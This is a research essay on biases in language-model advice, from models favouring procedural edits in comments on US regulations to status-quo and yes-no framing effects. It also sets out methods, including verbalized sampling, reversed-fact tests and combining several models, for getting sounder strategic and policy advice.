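*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found that language models hardly ever object when a government proposes a new policy, which suggests that they don't dislike new policies. Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments from anyone. The researchers collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. For their main test, they used 558 proposals, on which people had made 43,371 distinct claims, and asked five models from OpenAI and Meta how each proposal should change.

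The next table compares the claims of one of these models, GPT-5 mini, with those of the human commenters.

| Type of claim | GPT-5 mini (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a modification | 85.9 | 43.8 |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| Argues about procedure | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| Argues from values, such as fairness | 4.5 | 26.6 |
| Argues from personal experience | 0.8 | 5.8 |

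A nurse might comment that a proposed staffing rule would leave her alone on the night shift, and a union might call the same rule unjust. Language models are more likely to suggest that the agency clarify a definition or extend a deadline. The models commented on between 78% and 99% of the provisions in a typical proposal, while people commented on 46% and concentrated heavily on a few. When the models addressed a point that a real commenter had made, they argued both sides of it 18% of the time.

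Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the gap in opposition. The models had to say how the rule should change, which assumes there will be a rule, whereas real commenters could say they didn't want it. The commenters are also far from a random sample, since people who are content with a proposal have little reason to write to a government agency. A panel of informed people, asked the same question as the models, would surely have opposed fewer proposals than these commenters did. The shift from values and experience to procedure is harder to explain this way, because "how should this rule change?" leaves room for a moral argument or a story from work.

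Most models sided with government and industry more often than with labor unions. When a claim by GPT-4o mini addressed the same point as a real comment, it agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, had a much narrower range, from 68% for industry to 61% for unions. Spangher and colleagues note that other people also tended to disagree with the unions, though less than the models did.

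The researchers then asked the models to write as seven different personas, such as a union or an advocacy group. The share of the models' claims that matched something a person had said rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of what people had said, by 12 to 27 points, but mainly because most of them wrote three to six times as many claims. When a GPT model wrote as a union, it took a different stance but kept to procedural and economic arguments. Its agreement with real unions moved by only a few points, compared with 10 to 18 points for the Llama models. About three-quarters of the unions' own claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

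### Doing nothing and saying no

The turbine dilemma mixes status quo bias with omission bias, because keeping a policy usually means doing nothing. But when a policy will lapse unless somebody renews it, status quo bias favors renewal and omission bias favors letting it lapse. Psychologists separated the two biases in experiments with people in the early 1990s, but the Waterloo dilemmas were not designed to do so.

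Separate research has found evidence of omission bias in language models' moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the first of its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In that study, 285 Americans and the models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people, and whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

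The models also tended to answer "no". Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 40% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It then favors reporting 30% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average is 45%, and the 15-point difference between that and each figure is the bias toward "no". People's answers stayed fairly stable when questions were reworded this way. In the third study, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, the models showed both biases and people showed neither. In an earlier draft by Cheung and colleagues, GPT-4o was an exception and did not tend to answer "no".

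This yes–no bias could produce the Waterloo result without any status quo bias. A model might favor the plans 52% of the time, whether or not they are already in place, but answer "no" 18 percentage points too often. When asked whether to introduce a plan, it would answer "yes" 34% of the time. When asked whether to repeal the plan, it should answer "yes" 48% of the time but would do so only 30% of the time, and so would keep the plan in 70% of cases. The 34% and 70% figures are exactly the Waterloo averages.

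A habit of answering no would explain the whole result only if every question about an existing plan asked whether to repeal it, as the turbine question did. According to the University of Waterloo's description, the models answered "yes" to 70% of the plans already in place, which suggests that at least some questions asked whether to continue. For those questions, the habit would have lowered approval of existing plans and narrowed the gap. Separate results for "continue" and "repeal" questions would show how much each bias contributes.

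The models in the moral experiments date from 2024, so current models may behave differently, but the fourth study is still useful because it looked for the cause of the biases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maier concludes that training the model to be a good chatbot introduced the biases. A base model that answers almost at random would also appear unbiased, which weakens this conclusion. Random answering is less likely to explain Centaur's result, because Centaur had learned to answer as people do in experiments.

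### Green opinions, modest proposals

Models that are cautious about new policies still give progressive answers about the environment. Most of the 31 models that Kunkel and colleagues tested scored greener than the average German. The researchers also sorted the German public into five types, and every model's answers were closer to the three greener or undecided types than to the two that oppose environmental policy. All the models recommended behavior that would cut a person's emissions. Following the greenest advice would cut them by about four to five tons of carbon dioxide a year for someone who didn't already live that way.

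The models' answers on prices were less ambitious. Germany's environment agency estimates that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide does €300 of damage. Most of the models gave figures between €50 and €200, and 11 of them were at or below €100, not far from the 2025 average of €73 for European emission permits. Many also recommended a price below their own estimate of the damage. Kunkel and colleagues are wary of reading much into these answers, because models handle large sums erratically. But the answers suggest that a model can endorse strong environmental statements and still name a price close to the current one.

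In 2024, van der Ven and colleagues asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions, put the responsibility on governments, and played down the role of businesses and investors. Those chatbots are now well out of date, but GPT-5 mini's preference for modifying regulations is similar.

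A model can agree in an attitude survey that everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment without committing itself to anything. When it advises a staffer to repeal a particular law, it has to weigh what somebody would lose.

### Three possible reconciliations

A preference for whatever sounds agreeable could explain some of these findings, but not easily all of them. Using technology to help workers sounds kinder than replacing them, green opinions sound responsible, and asking for a modification is more polite than objecting. Cheung and colleagues also found that models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas about cooperation, such as whether to save water in a drought. But the models approved only a third of new plans, although a staffer who asks whether to go ahead with one would presumably like to hear yes. Their general tendency to answer "no"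 is also hard to explain this way.

Agreeableness could still explain a "no" if the raters who train a model reward answers that avoid risk, and the Llama comparison gives this some support. However, "agreeable" would then mean ambitious in business, principled in surveys and timid in policy, and an explanation this flexible could fit almost any result.

Another possibility is that models repeat what is common in writing on each subject. Business books and posts praise bold strategies. Lawyers and officials write most regulations and related documents, which focus on definitions, deadlines and legal authority. This would explain the main pattern, that advice leans in different directions on different subjects. It would also explain why advice on electric cars followed each country's market but lagged behind it, and perhaps why the carbon prices were close to the permit price.

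Spangher and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for their own results. A proposed rule is full of section numbers and defined terms, and they suggest that reading one pushes a model toward the kind of text that usually accompanies such rules. This would explain why personas changed so little, although earlier studies had found that personas could shift a model's answers to opinion surveys. They did not test the idea. If it is right, personas should also have little effect in other formal settings, such as contracts or court filings.

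The effect of relabeling is hard to explain by what people commonly write. Both versions of the turbine dilemma concern the same subject, so whatever people usually write about turbines and birds should affect both equally. Newspapers print many complaints about existing policies, so it isn't clear that texts about those policies tend to defend them.

The remaining possibility is that models favor whatever the wording presents as the default. If so, the advice should reverse when the label does. Of the three explanations, only this one directly predicts the Waterloo result. It also resolves the apparent conflict with the comments on regulations. Asking how a draft should change makes the draft the starting point, so the model edits it. Otherwise, a model that resists new plans should oppose new rules, since rejecting a rule keeps the law as it is.

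One experiment suggests that models may normally assume somebody had good reasons to choose an existing plan, and give the plan less weight when they know that nobody did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) told several models that status quo and default labels had been assigned at random and that switching was free. Several of the labels' average effects were then small, although informed advice in favor of an option still had a large effect. The experiment was too limited to rule out an effect of the labels.

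Wording can also change advice when no option is the default. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models changed their recommendations depending on whether the same probability was described as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. A small difference between two wordings is therefore weak evidence of status quo bias. The Waterloo gap is less likely to be a result of incidental wording, because it was large and held on average across 24 dilemmas and six models.

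The default explanation cannot account for the preference for differentiation in the basic business trials, because neither option was already in place. Most plausibly, a model first leans toward what people commonly write about a subject, and perhaps toward what sounds agreeable, and then shifts toward any existing plan in the question.

The builder's case shows how a lean toward fashion and a lean toward the existing plan could combine. Suppose a model recommends distinctive work to 80% of builders (odds of 4 to 1) when it knows nothing about their current strategy. Suppose also that an existing strategy has as much influence as the label did in the Waterloo averages, where changing it from new to existing multiplied the odds by about 4.5, or about 2.1 in each direction from the midpoint. The model would then recommend distinctive work to 89% of builders who already do it and 65% of those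 who compete on price. It would show a clear status quo bias and still recommend the fashionable strategy to most low-cost builders.

Researchers could test this by describing to a model firms that differ only in their current strategy, and asking about staying for half of them and about switching for the other half. If the advice depends only on wording, nearly every firm will get advice to carry on. If it depends on business fashion, both kinds of firm will get advice to do "distinctive work" equally often.

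## Whether better prompts, more context or several models help

A builder who suspects that a chatbot's advice is generic can reword the question, describe the firm in more detail or ask a second chatbot. Any of these might add options the builder hadn't considered or improve the choice among them, but adding options doesn't necessarily improve the choice.

Suppose a model's usual answer suits 40% of builders, while a list of ten strategies includes a suitable one for 90%. If builders pick the suitable strategy half the time when their list has one, 45% end up with a suitable strategy, which is hardly better than 40%. If they pick it a third of the time, only 30% do, and the usual answer would have served more of them.

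### Asking for several answers at once

The best-known prompt for widening the options is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks for several answers, each with a probability. The builder might write:

> We are a building firm with forty employees. We mostly build house extensions and small schools, and two bigger rivals keep underbidding us. Suggest five different strategies that experienced advisers might recommend. For each one, estimate the percentage of advisers who would choose it. The percentages should add up to 100.

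The reply might give 45% to distinctive work, 20% to competing on price, 15% to specializing in school repairs, 12% to a partnership with a larger contractor and 8% to taking only the most profitable jobs. A plain question would probably have produced only the first. The prompt defines the percentages because "probabilities" could also mean the chance that each strategy works.

There is good evidence that asking a model for all the alternatives in one reply represents them more accurately than asking the same question many times. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o tasks with a known target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. The model answered A in all 200 separate calls, but gave 70% and 30% when asked for the whole distribution in one reply.

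The measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the intended and actual shares. In this example the shares of A and B are both wrong by 0.3, so the error is 0.3. Over five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 with a plain request for one answer at a time. Telling the model about its bias, showing it examples and asking it to reason step by step all left the error at 0.43 or higher. Two other prompts each reduced it to 0.03. One asked for probabilities and the other only for a list of example answers, so asking for probabilities brought no further improvement.

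These tasks were easy for both prompts because the instructions stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test with 100 questions from US opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, its error against the real results was 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of public opinion reduced the error to 0.22, and verbalized sampling did about equally well. An error of 0.22 means 22% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the survey, so the prediction was much better but still rough. The builder couldn't check the percentages, since nobody has surveyed advisers about the firm.

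Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for all the answers in one reply gave the most varied set, ahead of asking for one or two at a time. So "give me ten different strategies" is probably about as useful to the builder as the longer prompt, though the percentages have the practical advantage of showing which suggestion the model would have given on its own.

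### Asking for something original

The builder could instead ask for an unusual strategy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with metaphors, using 15 models and 12 topics. They compared the plain request with five rewordings they had chosen in advance. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

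All five rewordings usually increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the two strongest, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas, which counts two equally common ideas as two, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea also rose, from 20% to around 40%, which makes the count less reliable.

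So the prompts made the usual idea less dominant, but they may have changed the style more than the content. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. Quality matters more for advice than for metaphors, because a strange strategy can ruin a firm.

Forbidding the usual answer is a cruder approach. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it gave 37 in 52% of calls. The answers varied a little more, but 37 replaced 42 as the most common answer. Similarly, when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common names in stories, new names took their place.

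Banning the usual advice could even do harm if everyone did it. In the imaginary town where ten builders shared a premium segment worth 100 and a low-cost segment worth 60, each earned 10 when all of them followed the usual advice to offer distinctive work. If all ten told their chatbots not to recommend distinctive work, and the chatbots sent them all to the low-cost segment, each would earn 6. A builder who finds two strategies on a list equally attractive would do better to toss a coin, because the result is unrelated to what the rivals' chatbots recommend.

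### Why a model can describe a spread that it can't produce

A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between those tokens. In some of the tasks Jang and colleagues set, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split needs a difference of only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17. The interface they used allows at most 2.

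A model can describe the split without any randomness, because "A 70%, B 30%" is a single text that it can give as its most likely answer. A list works for a related reason. The model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, so it can move on to an option that is missing, whereas each separate call starts without them and produces the same most likely answer. Later training can therefore make an unfashionable strategy almost impossible to get as a first answer while leaving the model able to list it.

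Jang and colleagues found that the sampling error grew during that later training. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. To test the cause more directly, they took the changes that supervised fine-tuning had made to the model's internal numbers and added increasing fractions of them to the base model. The error rose with the fraction, up to and including 125%. More training alone isn't enough to raise the error. A Qwen model trained much further on text other than instructions and answers had an error of 0.17, close to its base model's 0.20, while the assistant version's error was 0.54. However, none of the base models handled the more complicated targets well.

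People who use a model through a programming interface can also raise the temperature, but this tends to produce nonsense before it produces useful variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, attributes this to the shape of a typical distribution, which has a few very likely tokens followed by a long tail of good and bad ones mixed together.

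Suppose the usual word has a probability of 94%, ten good alternatives have 0.5% each, and 10,000 unsuitable words share the last 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the usual word falls to about 43% and the good alternatives together rise from 5% to 13%. But the unsuitable words rise from 1% to 44%, because there are so many of them.

The software can cut off the tail, but this removes good words along with the bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such losses multiply over the length of an answer. If each of ten choices keeps 80% of the good continuations, only about 11% of the good answers can still appear. Their tests used prompts such as requests for stories, and a language model judged which continuations were valid, so the numbers may differ for advice. Still, asking for a list seems the better way to find unusual options, since the model can write every item at an ordinary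 temperature.

### Which details should change the advice

A longer description of the firm helps only if it contains facts that bear on the decision and the model uses them. In the trendslop trials, company descriptions changed ChatGPT's answers only a little, perhaps because few of them contained a decisive fact. The builder can do better by thinking first about what would change a good adviser's mind:

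- Rules and contracts can exclude an option, as when the main customer must accept the lowest bid.
- A firm with six months of cash can't wait three years for a reputation to bring in work.
- Distinctive work is less attractive if five local firms already offer it.
- An owner who plans to sell up in two years may want a different strategy from one whose daughter will take over.

Other details, such as the order in which the builder lists the options or the firm's name, should make little or no difference. Personal details can do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made models more likely to agree with claims they should have questioned. A builder who adds a page about their own tastes and beliefs may therefore get advice that is more personal but no better suited to the firm.

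Anyone can test whether a model uses a particular fact by reversing it. The reversal should be a real one, because a description that just leaves the fact out doesn't point the other way. In the builder's case, one version could say that the council must accept the lowest bid, and the other that the council pays a fixed price and chooses the best design. The test then goes as follows:

1. Write down which way the fact should push the advice, and ask someone in the trade whether they agree.
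2. Prepare two descriptions that are identical apart from that fact. Leave it in its natural place, since a model may pay special attention to anything that comes last.
3. Put each description to the model ten times, in a new conversation each time and with the chatbot's memory switched off. Ask it to choose between distinctive work and price, and reverse the order of the two options in half of the runs.
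4. Count how often the model recommends distinctive work with each description.
5. Do the same with a change that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the council.

Suppose the model recommends distinctive work in nine of ten runs when the council chooses the best design, and in three of ten when it must take the lowest bid. The difference is 60 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

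√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/10] ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points. A difference of 60 points is more than three times that, so the fact almost certainly made a difference. If the counts were eight and six, the difference would be 20 points with a standard error of 20, and the builder would need many more runs to tell.

Counting a model's recommendations is more reliable than reading its reasons, because it might discuss the council's rule at length and still recommend distinctive work. Similarly, ChatGPT sometimes mentioned Estonian tax rules and then listed only foreign software.

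The result can mislead whether or not the advice changes. There may be a good reason for the advice to stay the same, for instance that the firm could replace the council with private clients, so the builder should get a second opinion on the fact before the test. If the advice changes, the model has used that fact, but the advice may still be wrong and the model may still overlook other facts. The test complements the one by Pradhan and colleagues, who kept the facts the same and reversed the user's leaning. Good advice should change more when a decisive fact changes than when the user's preference does.

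If the model ignores the fact, the builder can put it in the question and ask, "Since the council must accept the lowest bid, how do we win its contracts?" This will usually work, but only for someone who already knows which fact is decisive, and finding that out is a large part of why people want an adviser. A partial workaround is to ask the model which fact would change its recommendation if it were different. The builder can then reverse that fact and see whether the recommendation changes.

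### Five models that agree

If five chatbots all recommend distinctive work, the builder may feel much surer than after asking one. How much surer they should be depends on how independent the five answers are. Suppose each adviser gives a strategy a score with some random error, the errors all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n scores is

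σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With independent advisers it would be σ²/n. So n correlated advisers are worth as much as

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For five advisers with a correlation of 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. More advisers hardly help, because as n grows the result approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between advisers | Independent opinions in five | Most that any number can provide |
|---|---|---|
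| 0 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose the builder thinks distinctive work has a 50% chance of being the better strategy, and that one endorsement doubles the odds. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the chance to 97%. If the five are copies of one opinion, the odds only double and the chance rises to 67%. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the chance rises to about 70%.

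The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the right figure for strategic advice is uncertain. The study of highlighted sentences had no correct answers, so its agreement figures can't measure how often two models are wrong together.

Even independent models would provide little evidence if their advice were generic. One endorsement doubles the odds that a strategy is right only if a model recommends the strategy twice as often when the strategy is right as when it is wrong. Suppose a model recommends distinctive work to 95% of the builders who should do it and to 90% of those who shouldn't. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a builder should do distinctive work by 95/90, or about 1.06. Five independent endorsements of this kind raise the chance that the builder should do it from 50% to only 57%.

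An unexpected answer from the same model is more informative. The model recommends competing on price to 10% of the builders who should do so and to 5% of the others, so this answer doubles the odds that a builder should compete on price. A builder who knows that chatbots nearly always recommend distinctive work should take notice when one doesn't. The builder also needs to ask more than once, since a single odd answer could be an accident of sampling.

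### When a vote fails

*How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (simplycurious.blog, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a group of models that tended to miss different questions voted on the answers. The vote did worse than the best single model. The author's explanation is that models that miss the same question may also choose the same wrong answer, which a count of missed questions doesn't reveal.

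Mistakes that models share can decide a vote among them. Suppose two of five models give the right answer and three are wrong. If the three give different wrong answers, the right answer wins with two votes, because each wrong answer gets only one. If all three give the same wrong answer, that answer wins three votes to two. When models give advice and many recommendations are possible, one that several models favor could win in the same way.

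But a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even if the models don't tend to make the same mistakes. If one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. Voting reliably helps when the models are about equally accurate. The blog's experiment is one person's project, and its explanation may well be right, but differences in the models' accuracy would be enough to produce the result.

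On a test with an answer key, one can find the best model and use only that. The builder can't tell which chatbot gives the best strategic advice, so combining several may still be sensible. Combining them removes some random error, as it did when Doshi and colleagues combined many judgments of business models, but not the errors that all the chatbots share.

Using several models can also supply more options. Liu and colleagues tested 18 downloadable models of various sizes on 1,000 open-ended queries from real chats, allowing 50 answers per query. They scored each set of answers by diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The model with the best average scored 23.8%. A user who knew and chose the best model for each query would have scored 33.0%, so different models were good at different queries.

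Most of that gain is hard to get in practice. A program that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the best model for each query scored 26.3%. On the same test queries, taking half of the answers from each of the two best models scored 23.8%, the same as using just one. Picking a model at random scored 18.1%. A second chatbot may well suggest a strategy that the first one left out, but mixing models without knowing which is good at what probably won't give the builder a large gain.

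The scores also depend heavily on how much weight one gives to quality, and a builder might well prefer a few good strategies to many mediocre ones. The model that performed best on average was one of the smallest tested, a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 28 for a randomly chosen model, but its answers were worse on average.

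A second model is probably most useful as a critic. The builder can show it the first model's recommendation and ask for a fact about the firm that the recommendation overlooks, instead of asking it to vote. If the answer is that the council must accept the lowest bid, the builder can check the council's rules, so it doesn't matter whether the two models are independent.

### Choosing from the list

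Asking a model to pick the best of ten strategies it has listed may not help a builder, because models can be biased judges. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier research in which models acting as judges preferred text that resembled their own. The model may therefore pick the answer it would have given without the list. If the builder adds a plan of their own, the model may mark it down because it reads differently.

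Current models also fall short of skilled people on some professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Epoch's tasks are few and not much like business advice. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October as 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists planning a research project among the tasks. This is probably the closest to choosing a strategy, because many plans are defensible and someone has to decide which is worth the time.

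In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That figure covers all the tasks, including graphic design, so it is only weak evidence of how well the models would choose a strategy.

The builder can compare strategies more fairly by deciding what matters, such as cash needed in the first year, before seeing any options. It also helps to rewrite every option in two plain sentences, so that neither style nor length reveals who wrote it, and to compare each pair of options in both orders. The model can then estimate how each option does on each criterion, and the builder chooses.

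People are not always good at choosing among ideas either, which may be why some of the Kenyan business owners in the trial by Otis and colleagues lost money with an AI assistant. A longer list can help an owner with good judgment, but it also gives a struggling owner more chances to choose badly. One piece of common, well-tested advice could be more useful to a struggling owner than ten original ideas.

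### When people also disagree about values

The builder knows roughly what success would look like. A public decision is harder because informed people may disagree about what to aim for as well as what will happen. Suppose a town is considering a ban on cars in its high street, and a model estimates that each year the ban would cost shops £200,000 and prevent four injuries, or £50,000 per injury. A councilor who values preventing an injury at £60,000 should support the ban, and one who values it at £40,000 should oppose it. They disagree about values, so better estimates won't settle it unless the cost per injury moves outside that range.

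Two other councilors may both value preventing an injury at £75,000 and still disagree, because one expects four fewer injuries and the other expects two, which would raise the cost to £100,000 per injury prevented. Evidence from similar towns could help them agree. A model can do this arithmetic for every combination of estimates and values, which helps the council find out whether its members disagree about the estimates or the values.

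Asking a model for many answers can be useful here, since it may produce positions that the council had overlooked, such as a ban on Saturdays only. The percentages deserve less weight. A model's estimate that 55% of residents would support the ban is a rough guess about opinion, and even with a correct figure, the councilors would still have to judge how much an injury matters.

The reversed-fact test works for the factual part of the question. If the estimate changes from four fewer injuries to none, a recommendation based on safety should change too. The council can test values the same way, by telling the model in one version that safety comes first and in the other that the survival of the shops does. The advice should follow the stated priority, which isn't sycophancy as long as the model's estimates of injuries and takings stay the same in both versions.

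If five models independently estimated about four fewer injuries, their agreement would be some evidence for that number, though weaker to the extent that they share errors. Their agreement that the ban is worthwhile is much harder to count as evidence. The calculation with doubled odds requires an estimate of how often an adviser's endorsement is right, and there is no record of correct trade-offs between injuries and shop takings to base one on. The models may agree because their developers trained them on similar examples.

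For the same reason, a model that recommends for or against the ban has to put some value on avoiding an injury, even if it doesn't state one. Pradhan and colleagues found that models often steer users without disclosing a view of their own. The council can ask the model at what cost per injury avoided its recommendation would change.
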